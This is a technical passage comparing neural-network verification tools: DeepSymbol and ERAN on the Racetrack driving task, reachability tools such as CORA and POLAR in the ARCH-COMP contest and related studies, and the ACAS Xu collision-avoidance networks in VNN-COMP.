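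Baier and colleagues call Racetrack a toy example, far from the real problems of automated driving. The vehicle sees the whole map from above, and nothing else on the map moves. They plan to add the missing features step by step, including traffic, continuous motion and a driver's limited view. Perspicuous Computing's *Racetrack Variants* describes later versions with fuel tanks, different engines, and surfaces such as ice and sand, each with its own level of noise.

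## ERAN and DeepSymbol on the same Racetrack task

Christakis and colleagues repeated some of the Racetrack experiments with ERAN in place of DeepSymbol. They kept the same C program, steering networks and program analyzer (Crab), so the comparison shows how much the choice of network analyzer matters for proofs about runs of up to 50 moves. They ran ERAN with DeepPoly, and DeepSymbol with intervals plus symbolic propagation.

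### How DeepSymbol works

Plain intervals lose precision when a network adds or subtracts neurons that depend on the same input. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) avoid part of this loss by tracking a formula as well as a range for each neuron.

Each network input gets a symbol that stands for its unknown value. For an affine neuron, DeepSymbol inserts the previous layer's expressions into the neuron's formula, collects the terms and computes the range of the result. At a ReLU $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ whose input has the range $[l, u]$, there are three cases:

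- If $l \ge 0$, DeepSymbol keeps the expression for $x$.
- If $u \le 0$, it sets the output to 0.
- If $l < 0 < u$, it drops the expression and starts a fresh symbol $s$, for which it records only that $0 \le s \le u$.

This is sound because the ReLU's output always lies between 0 and $u$. DeepSymbol loses precision only in the unstable case, where it discards the output's dependence on the input.

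Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 3y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. For $x$ in $[4, 6]$ and $y$ in $[3, 4]$, both ReLUs are stable, so DeepSymbol simplifies the output to $x + 4y$ and gets the exact range, $[16, 22]$. Plain intervals give $[14, 24]$.

If $y$ lies in $[4.5, 5]$ instead, $x - y$ ranges over $[-1, 1.5]$ and its ReLU becomes unstable. The output is now $2x + 3y - s$ with $s$ in $[0, 1.5]$, which gives $[20, 27]$. Plain intervals give the same range, so one unstable neuron is enough to remove the whole advantage over them. DeepPoly's rules give $[21.2, 26]$, and the true range is $[21.5, 26]$.

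### The small network with DeepSymbol

In the small network from the earlier sections, three of the four ReLUs are unstable, so DeepSymbol introduces three new symbols, each with range $[0, 2]$.

| Neuron | DeepSymbol expression | DeepSymbol range | DeepPoly range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_5$ | $s_1$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $s_2$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$, $x_9$ | $s_1 + s_2$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 3]$ |
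| $x_8$ | $s_1 - s_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_{10}$, $x_{12}$ | $s_3$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + 1$ | $[1, 7]$ | $[1, 5.5]$ |
| $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $s_1 + s_2 + 1$ | $[1, 5]$ | $[1, 4]$ |

The analysis in the last row proves the property with the true minimum margin of 1, because $s_3$ cancels. It cancels only if the analyzer subtracts the two expressions before computing any range.

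DeepSymbol's bounds on the individual neurons are no tighter here than plain intervals, because it no longer tracks that $x_5$ and $x_6$ depend on the same inputs. DeepPoly's linear upper bounds preserve this dependence, so its maximum for $x_7$ is 3 instead of 4.

### Which of the two is more precise

If every ReLU is stable and the inputs form a box, both analyses return the exact range of each output.

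At an unstable ReLU, DeepSymbol in effect encloses the graph in a rectangle of width $u - l$ and height $u$. DeepPoly's two lines enclose a region with at most half the rectangle's area. When the lower line has slope 0, this region lies entirely inside the rectangle.

But when $u > -l$, DeepPoly uses the lower line $y \ge x$, which is negative when $x < 0$. For $x$ in $[-1, 2]$, DeepPoly's lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $-1$, while DeepSymbol's is 0, the true minimum. So although DeepPoly is usually tighter, DeepSymbol can sometimes prove a property that DeepPoly can't.

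DeepSymbol's developers don't settle how often this happens. A longer account of the method by Yang, Li and colleagues, *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation*, ranks DeepPoly above zonotopes in precision but doesn't place intervals with symbolic propagation in that ranking. Its experiments compare DeepSymbol with AI2's methods and a solver-based verifier, but not with DeepPoly.

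They do prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks and a box of inputs, DeepSymbol with intervals is more precise than the older zonotopes in the Apron library. This result doesn't extend to DeepZ, whose upper bound on $x_{11}$ in the small network is 5.5. They also prove that DeepSymbol gains nothing on such networks by using the older zonotopes instead of intervals. Intervals were therefore a sensible choice for Racetrack's fully connected networks.

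Their MNIST experiments show how much DeepSymbol depends on stable neurons. They used the brightening perturbation from the AI2 experiments and a network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The table shows how many of the network's 1,800 neurons each method proved stable for one image.

| $\delta$ | Plain intervals | Zonotopes | DeepSymbol with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 469 | 770 | 1,773 |
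| 0.4 | 271 | 350 | 741 |
| 0.6 | 177 | 200 | 263 |

At $\delta = 0.1$, DeepSymbol can follow nearly the whole network exactly. At 0.6, it has little advantage left.

Each Racetrack analysis begins with one exact vehicle state, so every neuron has a single value at the first call to the network, and ERAN and DeepSymbol must agree, apart from rounding. They can differ only once noise has made several vehicle states possible.

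The interface to Crab also makes the tools more alike, because it passes on only an interval for each of the nine confidence values and drops all relations between them. Suppose that $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$ in the small network were the confidence values of two accelerations. DeepSymbol would return $[1, 7]$ and $[0, 2]$, and DeepPoly would return $[1, 5.5]$ and $[0, 2]$. The intervals overlap in both cases, so Crab would have to consider both accelerations, even though each tool can prove that $x_{11}$ is always larger. Adding a neuron for the difference between each pair of outputs, 36 in all, would avoid losing this information.

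### Results with environment noise

The main comparison uses well-trained networks and the mildest environment noise. The last two columns show the combined total of green cells, from which the vehicle provably reaches a goal, and blue cells, from which it provably avoids a crash.

| Map | Start cells | Green, DeepSymbol | Green, ERAN | Blue, DeepSymbol | Blue, ERAN | No crash, DeepSymbol | No crash, ERAN |
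|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barto-small | 233 | 216 | 214 | 1 | 7 | 217 | 221 |
| barto-big | 549 | 455 | 459 | 0 | 4 | 455 | 463 |
| ring | 685 | 499 | 485 | 6 | 71 | 505 | 556 |

Christakis and colleagues give no number of blue cells for DeepSymbol on barto-big, which presumably means that there were none.

The green totals differ by less than 1% of the start cells on the two barto maps and by 2% on ring, and neither tool is ahead on all three. The totals for avoiding a crash differ more, with ERAN ahead on every map. On ring, ERAN proved 51 (10%) more cells free of crashes than DeepSymbol did.

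The most striking difference is ERAN's 71 blue cells on ring. The simplest explanation that fits the totals is that, with DeepSymbol, 14 of these cells are green, 6 are blue and 51 are red. In that case, ERAN's bounds ruled out a crash from those 51 cells but weren't tight enough to show that the vehicle arrives within 50 moves. Other combinations also fit, and Christakis and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

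The paper calls the results "almost identical" early on, next to the map of barto-small, and "comparable" where it gives the figures. "Almost identical" is fair for the totals on barto-small but too strong for ring, where ERAN left 129 cells red and DeepSymbol left 180. The paper also reports similar results for other variants but doesn't give those figures.

### Results with network noise

With network noise and a threshold of 0.25, ERAN was ahead on all three maps:

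| Map | Green, DeepSymbol | Green, ERAN | ERAN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| barto-small | 170 | 181 | 6% |
| barto-big | 109 | 131 | 20% |
| ring | 195 | 203 | 4% |

This pattern would be expected if DeepPoly's upper bounds are usually tighter, since every upper bound above 0.25 adds a move for Crab to follow. With environment noise alone, a loose upper bound matters less, because an acceleration with an upper bound of 0.26 is still excluded if another always has a confidence of at least 0.5.

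Christakis and colleagues call ERAN's results here slightly better, which is accurate for barto-small and ring but understates its lead on barto-big. They did not measure the bounds, so the explanation is a guess.

### Running times

Neither tool was faster on every map. The table gives the average time per start cell and, in brackets, the share of that time spent analysing the network.

| Noise | Map | DeepSymbol | ERAN |
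|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | barto-small | 14 min 53 s (30%) | 8 min 11 s (38%) |
| Environment | barto-big | 18 min 55 s (16%) | 16 min 42 s (57%) |
| Environment | ring | 11 min 33 s (27%) | 18 min 18 s (54%) |
| Network | barto-small | 15 min 41 s (37%) | 8 min 24 s (45%) |
| Network | barto-big | 13 min 24 s (21%) | 14 min 10 s (65%) |
| Network | ring | 7 min 57 s (26%) | 13 min 11 s (54%) |

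ERAN took roughly half as long as DeepSymbol on barto-small but about 60% longer on ring. On barto-big, which tool was faster depended on the kind of noise. Christakis and colleagues analysed many cells at once on a 48-core machine. The three maps with environment noise took a total of 8 hours 11 minutes with DeepSymbol and 8 hours 48 minutes with ERAN.

Multiplying the times by the shares roughly shows where the differences come from. On barto-big with environment noise, the network analysis took about 3 minutes per cell with DeepSymbol and almost 10 with ERAN. The rest of the work took about 16 minutes with DeepSymbol and 7 with ERAN, perhaps because ERAN's tighter bounds left Crab with fewer possible moves to follow. On ring with the same noise, the rest took about 8.5 minutes with either tool, so ERAN's slower network analysis made the whole run slower. On barto-small, both parts took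 less time with ERAN.

A network analyzer's speed on a single call is therefore a poor guide to how long the whole proof will take, because its bounds also affect how much work Crab has to do and probably how often Crab calls the network.

### Did both tools prove the same cells?

Similar totals don't show that the tools succeeded on the same cells. If two tools colour $G_1$ and $G_2$ of $n$ cells green, at least $G_1 + G_2 - n$ cells are green with both (or none, if this number is negative), and at most the smaller of $G_1$ and $G_2$. For the runs with environment noise, this gives:

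| Map | Green with both tools | Green with only one tool |
|---|---|---|
| barto-small | 197 to 214 | 2 to 36 |
| barto-big | 365 to 455 | 4 to 184 |
| ring | 299 to 485 | 14 to 386 |

On barto-small, the overlap has to be large because nearly every cell is green. On ring, the tools could disagree about more than half of the cells, given their totals. With network noise, they might share no green cells on barto-big or ring. The actual overlap is probably much larger, since the same cells should be easy for both tools, such as those from which the vehicle soon reaches a goal. Christakis and colleagues print a coloured map for each tool but don't count the cells on which the maps differ.

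On ring, ERAN has 14 fewer green cells and 51 fewer red ones than DeepSymbol, so the two tools must colour at least 65 cells, or 9% of the map, differently. Based on the totals, the minimum is 6 cells on barto-small and 8 on barto-big.

Neither tool proved everything the other did. On ring, DeepSymbol proved that the vehicle reaches a goal from at least 14 cells where ERAN could not, and ERAN ruled out a crash from at least 51 cells where DeepSymbol could not. On barto-small, the corresponding counts were at least 2 and at least 4 cells.

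### Combining the proofs

If both tools are sound, these differences are not contradictions, and a user can accept a proof from either tool. On ring, combining their proofs would give at least 499 green cells and at least 556 cells proved free of crashes, and neither tool reached both figures alone.

Christakis and colleagues suggest running several network analyzers in parallel. A user in a hurry would take the first result, and a user who cares more about proving safety would wait and combine all the results. The faster tool may fail on a cell that the slower one can prove, so a user in a hurry would do better to stop at the first proof that the vehicle reaches a goal.

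A closer combination might prove even more. At every call to the network, Crab could run both tools and intersect their intervals, because the true confidence lies in both. Suppose the tools return these bounds for two accelerations:

| | Acceleration A | Acceleration B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | $[0.5, 0.8]$ | $[0.1, 0.6]$ |
| Tool 2 | $[0.35, 0.7]$ | $[0.15, 0.45]$ |
| Intersection | $[0.5, 0.7]$ | $[0.15, 0.45]$ |

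Neither tool alone can rule out B, because each tool's intervals for A and B overlap. Intersecting the two tools' intervals does rule it out, because A's confidence is at least 0.5 and B's is at most 0.45. This could prove cells that are red with both tools, but it would require running two network analyses at every call. Christakis and colleagues did not try it.

### How far agreement supports the proofs

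Comparing the tools in this experiment can't reveal a false proof, because neither combination ever returns "violated". If an error made one tool's bounds too narrow, some unsafe cells might be marked green, and the tool would look more precise in the totals. There is no sign that this happened, but ERAN's extra crash-free cells on ring don't by themselves show whether ERAN is more precise or less sound.

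Two verification results can contradict each other only if at least one comes from a verifier that can report counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found such a contradiction when they used DeepSymbol's bounds to speed up the complete verifier Reluplex on an aircraft collision-avoidance network. For one property, Reluplex reported a counterexample when it ran alone but reported that none existed when it used DeepSymbol's bounds. They suspect a floating-point error. Running the network on the reported counterexample could have shown whether it was genuine.

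Rounding is also a possible weak point in the Racetrack proofs. DeepPoly widens its bounds to allow for rounding in 64-bit arithmetic. Yang and colleagues' soundness argument for DeepSymbol relies on exact substitution of expressions and doesn't cover rounding in DeepSymbol's own calculations.

The two combinations share most of their possible sources of error. Both use Crab, handle arrays and convert between integers and floating-point numbers in the same way, and analyze the same C program and networks. If Crab handled a loop incorrectly, or the program's crash test missed an obstacle, the two combinations could agree on every cell and both be wrong. Their agreement is evidence only about the network analysis, where they differ, and even there both treat affine neurons and stable ReLUs exactly.

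Jianlin Li, one of DeepSymbol's developers, is also an author of the Racetrack study. There is no sign that this favoured DeepSymbol, which came out slightly behind. But the research team probably knew DeepSymbol much better than ERAN, which can affect how well each tool is configured.

Similar results may also mean that the task doesn't require much precision from the network analyzer. Crab alone proved nothing, but Christakis and colleagues don't report a run with plain intervals, the obvious next step up. If plain intervals had also proved more than 90% of barto-small, we could learn little about DeepSymbol or ERAN from their close match there. If plain intervals had proved almost nothing, the match would show that both tools recover precision that the proofs need.

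Christakis and colleagues published their source code and a ready-made installation, so other groups can repeat the runs. The project page by Perspicuous Computing lists both network analyzers but doesn't mention a repetition by anyone else. Rerunning the code would check the counts and times but would reproduce any error in the shared parts. An exhaustive search through the vehicle's possible states, written separately from Crab, would be a stronger test because it would show which red cells are actually safe and whether any green cells are unsafe.

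## Shared control benchmarks with continuous motion

The vehicle in Racetrack jumps from one grid cell to another, so an analysis can list the cells where it might be. Real vehicles move continuously, and engineers describe their motion with a differential equation

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u),$$

where $x$ is the state (such as positions, angles and speeds), $u$ is the control signal and $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes. A network that controls such a system usually reads the state at fixed intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds, and holds its output constant in between. Engineers call this *sample-and-hold*.

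### Why the enclosures grow

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, analyse such a system by repeating four steps for each control period:

1. Compute a set that contains every output the network can give for the current set of states.
2. Combine these outputs with the states.
3. Follow the differential equation for the whole combined set, which gives an enclosure of the motion during the period and another of the states at its end.
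4. Use the enclosure at the end as the starting set for the next period.

The third step is approximate too, because no algorithm can compute the exact reachable states of every nonlinear system. Any unreachable state that enters the enclosure in one period counts as a possible starting state in the next, so errors build up.

A system with one state variable shows how quickly this can happen. Its motion is $\dot{x} = u$, and its network computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-x$. If the network holds each output for 0.5 seconds, the next state is $x + 0.5u = 0.5x$, so the distance from zero halves every period.

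If $x$ lies in $[-r, r]$ and the tool tracks only the range of $u$, also $[-r, r]$, it must allow for $x = r$ and $u = r$ together, even though the network never outputs $u = r$ when $x = r$. The tool's bound on the next state is then $1.5r$, so the enclosure grows while the real set shrinks.

DeepZ's rule for ReLU gives $u = -x + \tfrac{r}{4}e_1 - \tfrac{r}{4}e_2$. On its own, this is a worse bound on $u$, because it allows values up to $1.5r$. But it keeps the connection between $u$ and $x$, so most of $x$ cancels correctly in the next state:

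$$x + 0.5u = 0.5x + \tfrac{r}{8}e_1 - \tfrac{r}{8}e_2,$$

which is at most $0.75r$. Starting from $[-1, 1]$, the largest possible distance from zero is:

| Periods | True value | Using only the range of $u$ | Using DeepZ's expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 57.7 | 0.056 |

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives this loss of dependence as the main reason tools designed to bound a network's outputs do badly in closed loops.

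The motion can cause similar losses even without a network. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. After eight such turns the real square is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new box after each turn ends with one whose sides are 16 times as long. This is called the wrapping effect.

Many tools therefore use *Taylor models*, which combine a polynomial in the starting state with an interval that covers the error. The polynomial can preserve dependence on the starting state over many control periods, but the error interval can't. Once that interval dominates, a Taylor model is hardly better than plain intervals.

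### The ARCH-COMP contest

ARCH-COMP is a yearly contest for tools that verify continuous systems, and one of its categories is for systems with network controllers. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe the results of five tools on 12 benchmarks. ERAN was not among them, although some of the tools use closely related methods:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of noise terms and can therefore describe curved, non-convex sets.
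- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion.
- immrax also uses CROWN. It builds a larger system in which a single trajectory bounds all the trajectories of the original.
- JuliaReach uses DeepZ's zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion.
- NNV uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes with extra linear constraints on the noise terms. For nonlinear motion it relies on CORA.

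Each team chose its own settings and submitted its tool before the report was written. All tools ran on the same server, with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory. The teams publish their code, and the organisers don't rank the tools.

Some benchmarks have several versions, with different networks or starting conditions, which makes 23 problems in total. In the table, a dash means the team gave no result, and "smaller set" means it proved the property only for a smaller set of starting states.

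| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| TORA (cart on a spring), ReLU network | proved | proved | proved | proved | – |
| TORA, two other networks | both proved | both proved | both proved | both proved | both proved |
| Unicycle | proved | proved | proved | unknown | – |
| Aircraft climb advice, middle acceleration (4 problems) | 2 proved, 2 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | – |
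| Aircraft climb advice, worst acceleration (4 problems) | 1 proved, 3 violated | 1 proved, 3 violated | – | 1 proved, 3 violated | – |
| Single pendulum | proved | proved | proved | proved | violated |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | unknown | proved | proved | unknown | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust network | violated | violated | violated | unknown | – |
| Airplane | violated | violated | violated | violated | – |
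| Attitude control | proved | proved | proved | unknown | violated |
| Quadrotor | proved | proved | smaller set | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | smaller set | unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, standard network | proved | proved | unknown | unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, robust network | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | smaller set | unknown | – | unknown | – |

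Of the 23 problems, 21 were each settled by at least two tools, and no tool fully settled the other two. If "smaller set" results count as unknown, there are 15 unknowns, with eight for NNV, three each for CORA and JuliaReach, and one for CROWN-Reach. The official tables treat "smaller set" results inconsistently, marking CORA's as verified but JuliaReach's two as unknown.

All the verdicts agree on 19 of the 21 settled problems. Both contradictions involve immrax, which analyses a different system because it assumes that the network reacts continuously. The other four tools assume sample-and-hold, and their verdicts never contradict each other.

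This agreement is better evidence than the match between ERAN and DeepSymbol on Racetrack, because these tools can also report violations. But the tools aren't fully independent. For example, NNV uses CORA for nonlinear motion, so an error in CORA could affect both.

One of the contradictions may just be a mistake in the report. For attitude control, the results table lists immrax's verdict as violated, but the text describes the benchmark as verified. The organisers define the property as avoiding an unsafe set, then write that the goal is to show that the property does not hold, which may have caused the confusion.

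CartPole is hard partly because its network acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 periods. CORA proved the property after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. The nonlinear safety condition, which the organisers blame for the difficulty of spacecraft docking, can't be the only cause. CORA's enclosure grew out of control before that condition became relevant, even though simulated runs looked stable.

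GoTube, an earlier entrant, avoided this kind of growth by not carrying approximation errors from one time step to the next (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). The tool is statistical, so its results hold only with a chosen level of confidence and aren't proofs in the sense used here.

The newest edition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), used the same benchmarks and hardware as the 2025 edition. NNV and ERAN did not take part, and the four tools that did gave the same verdicts as in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster on several problems after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. Its time for the less robust double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

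### The single pendulum, tool by tool

The single pendulum is a ball on a rod, with a motor at the pivot that has to swing it towards the upright position. With the benchmark's values for mass, length and gravity, the equation of motion is

$$\ddot{\theta} = 2\sin\theta + 8T,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright in radians and $T$ is the motor's torque. The network sets $T$ every 0.05 seconds from the angle and the angular velocity. Kochdumper and colleagues list it as having two hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons.

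The pendulum starts at an angle $\theta$ between 1 and 1.175, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2, so it may already be falling away from upright. The property requires $\theta$ to stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. The network therefore has ten control periods to bring the angle below 1.

| Tool | Verdict | Pieces of the starting set | Time, 2025 | Time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
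| CROWN-Reach | proved | no splitting reported | 0.63 s | 0.65 s |
| CORA | proved | no splitting reported | 3.8 s | 4.1 s |
| JuliaReach | proved | 12 | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| NNV | proved | 1,400 | 99.5 s | – |
| immrax | violated | – | 0.005 s | 0.03 s |

The organisers print plots of the enclosures but not their widths, so the number of pieces is the best available indication of tightness. Smaller pieces give tighter enclosures. NNV's team used 1,400 pieces, though it may not have needed that many.

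immrax's verdict comes with a simulated run from the corner of the starting set with the largest angle and velocity. After 0.5 seconds the angle is still above 1. This doesn't refute the four proofs, since the simulated network reacts continuously. But it suggests that the margin is small, and that the proofs may depend on the controller's exact timing.

### The POLAR comparison

Huang and colleagues compared their tool, POLAR, with four others on 28 combinations of system and network. POLAR uses Taylor models. To slow the growth of the error interval, it tracks how the linear part of each layer transforms earlier errors, instead of enclosing them in a new box at each layer.

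| Tool | Problems it could handle | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 28 | 28 |
| ReachNN* | 25 | 20 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 16 | 13 |
| Sherlock | 6 | 6 |

The researchers couldn't get the fifth tool, NNV, to prove any of the properties.

The tools differed most on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The quadrotor has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control periods. POLAR took 21 minutes to prove that it does. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three periods, and in the fourth its error interval for the network's output reached $10^{15}$. NNV ran out of memory in the first period.

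The result also depends heavily on the size of the starting set. The quadrotor's position and velocity start within a given radius of zero. The table shows the width of POLAR's error interval for the altitude after 50 periods, with fourth-order polynomials.

| Starting radius | Plain Taylor models | Full POLAR method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.00006 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.00081 |
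| 0.4 | failed | 0.037 |

With the full method, the error becomes about three times as wide when the radius doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, and about 46 times as wide when the radius doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. At a radius of 0.4, the error is almost a third as wide as the target range.

ARCH-COMP uses a quadrotor with the same equations and the same starting radius of 0.4. In 2025, CORA proved the property in 30 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a radius of 0.004. Covering the full six-dimensional starting set with boxes of that size would take $100^6$, or one trillion, boxes.

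### The maze: proving one step instead of fifty

Another way to deal with accumulated error is not to follow the system over time at all. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, look for a region $R$ that meets three conditions:

- $R$ contains every starting state.
- $R$ lies inside the safe area.
- From every state in $R$, one step leads to another state in $R$.

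If all three hold, the system stays safe forever. Such a region is called an *inductive invariant*. Because the proof covers only one step, errors can't accumulate.

In the one-variable example, the region $[-1, 1]$ works, and splitting it once at 0 is enough to prove this. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, $u$ lies in $[-1, 0]$, so the next state lies in $[-0.5, 1]$. By symmetry, the next state from $[-1, 0]$ lies in $[-1, 0.5]$. Both ranges are inside $[-1, 1]$, so the property holds for any number of steps. Without the split, using only the range of $u$ gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$ after one step, and the bounds reached 57.7 after ten.

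Zhou and Tripakis automate this splitting. The library auto_LiRPA bounds the network's outputs on each piece of $R$, and a general constraint solver, Z3, checks the step. If the check is inconclusive, the method cuts the piece into smaller ones.

In this benchmark, an object moves through a two-dimensional "maze", which is just a rectangular safe area. The network takes the position $(x, y)$ as input and outputs $(a, b)$, and the object moves to $(x + 0.1a,\; y + 0.1b)$. The safe area is $[0.22, 0.98] \times [0.54, 0.98]$, and the proposed region $R$ is $[0.25, 0.95] \times [0.55, 0.95]$. The tests used nine networks, each with two layers of between 32 and 1,024 neurons.

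The comparison also included NNV and JuliaReach, each run for 50 steps on every network. JuliaReach doesn't support discrete steps, so it ran on a version of the maze converted to continuous motion.

| Neurons per layer | NNV, 50 steps | JuliaReach, 50 steps | Inductive invariant, any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | unknown | proved | proved |
| 128 | proved | proved | not proved |
| 512 | unknown | unknown | proved |
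| 1,024 | proved | unknown | proved |
| 32, 48, 56, 64 and 256 | proved | proved | proved |

The invariant proofs show that NNV and JuliaReach returned "unknown" because their enclosures were too loose, not because the networks were unsafe. Each invariant check took about three seconds or less.

Zhou and Tripakis write that their tool verified safety in every case, but their results include an exception. For the network with 128 neurons per layer, the tool showed that a step from some states in $R$ leads out of it. The network may still be safe, since the object may never reach those states, and leaving $R$ doesn't necessarily mean leaving the safe area. A different region might work, but someone has to propose it. The method can show that the object never leaves the safe area, but not that it reaches its goal.

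This was not meant as a systematic comparison. Zhou and Tripakis don't report splitting the starting set for NNV or JuliaReach, although both tools finished within seconds and there was probably enough time to do so.

### How tuning and the choice of benchmarks affect the results

Settings can decide whether a tool proves a property or reports "unknown". In ARCH-COMP, JuliaReach's team varied the error tolerance between benchmarks, from $10^{-9}$ to 0.5, and used up to 240 pieces. The reported times exclude the work of finding such settings.

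An "unknown" result may mean that the team stopped early. CORA's run on the less robust double pendulum ended without a proof after 4 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the property in 67 seconds by splitting the problem into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in 40 minutes with 72 pieces. CORA can also split problems, and it took seven minutes to prove the property of the standard navigation network that way. With more time, it might have proved the pendulum property too.

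Results also depend on who runs the tool. Huang and colleagues could not prove anything with NNV on a machine with 16 GB of memory. At ARCH-COMP in 2025, NNV's own developers proved all three TORA properties on a server with about 60 times as much memory. They split the starting set into 768 pieces for one property and 384 for another. NNV had also been developed for four more years by then.

To avoid unfair tuning, Kochdumper and colleagues used published results, for which they say each tool's developers had chosen the settings. But some of these results come from papers about other tools, with Sherlock's times taken from a paper on JuliaReach and ReachNN*'s from the paper on Verisig 2.0. The results also come from different computers, so the times aren't directly comparable. The verdicts can also differ between papers. Kochdumper and colleagues list ReachNN* as failing on one small tanh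 network, while Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded in 75 seconds.

The tool developers also choose the ARCH-COMP benchmarks together, and the organisers acknowledge that the selection may favour some tools. For example, the robust navigation network was trained with a method from CORA's developers, and CORA verified it in 2 seconds, compared with 423 seconds for the standard network. Other tools benefited too, since all five tools proved the robust network safe and only two did so for the standard one.

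None of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so the contest provides little evidence about how the tools handle larger controllers. The benchmarks have also stayed the same since 2024, so returning teams have had time to tune their tools to them. Sasaki and colleagues suggest adding larger networks and more complex motion.

The aircraft benchmark strongly affects the totals because it supplies eight of the 23 problems. It doesn't involve continuous motion, and the CORA and JuliaReach teams had to write special algorithms for it. Its original property covers every acceleration the pilot might choose after each piece of advice. The teams instead used either the middle acceleration every time or, at each step, the one that brings the aircraft closest together at that step. Even the worst choice at each step may not be the worst over ten steps, so none of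 these proofs establishes the original property.

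## The same aircraft networks in the yearly verification competition

ERAN does not appear in the ARCH-COMP results above, but in 2021 it entered VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers. One benchmark that year was ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. The 2026 edition used the same networks, properties and time limit, so this is one of the few tasks on which ERAN's results can be compared with those of current tools.

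### The ACAS Xu networks

These are the aircraft networks from the earlier sections, which Reluplex, DeepSymbol, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method all analysed. The 45 networks each have 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (do nothing), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

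Two further quantities determine which network is in use. According to MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, they are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine possible values from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advice, which has five. Each combination has its own network, for 45 in total. The files are public, and MathWorks' tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows how to check them against the competition's properties.

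The ten properties come from Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on Reluplex. The first is the one that Albarghouthi describes:

$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.691, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 1{,}145, \quad v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; y_{\text{clear}} \le 1{,}500.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet, $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are the speeds in feet per second of the system's own aircraft and the other aircraft, and $y_{\text{clear}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict". The two angles may take any value. The second property has the same precondition and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest (worst) of the five scores.

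The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Judging by the order in which Ladner and colleagues list the 2026 results, the first property holds on all 45 networks and the second fails on 39 of them. So most of these networks sometimes give doing nothing the highest score, which means the worst option, even though the other aircraft is slow and more than ten miles away. The first property doesn't prevent this because it only keeps that score below 1,500, which can still be the highest of the five.

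None of this shows whether two aircraft stay apart. A network that gave "clear of conflict" a score of zero on every input would have the first property and would never avoid anything. Even a better property covers only one piece of advice at one moment. A proof of separation would have to follow both aircraft over time and account for the other aircraft's actions, the accuracy of the sensors, and how each piece of advice affects which network is used next. ARCH-COMP's climb-advice benchmark follows a related system over ten steps, but only for particular choices of acceleration.

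### How the competition scores answers

In 2026 a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" earned zero. The organisers added up each tool's points on each benchmark and scaled the totals so that the best tool got 100 and none got less than zero. Each team chose its own settings and one of three cloud machines of equal cost.

One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, which can decide a ranking. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers called safeNLP, NeuralSAT settled 963 of 1,080 problems and got 86 penalties. That comes to

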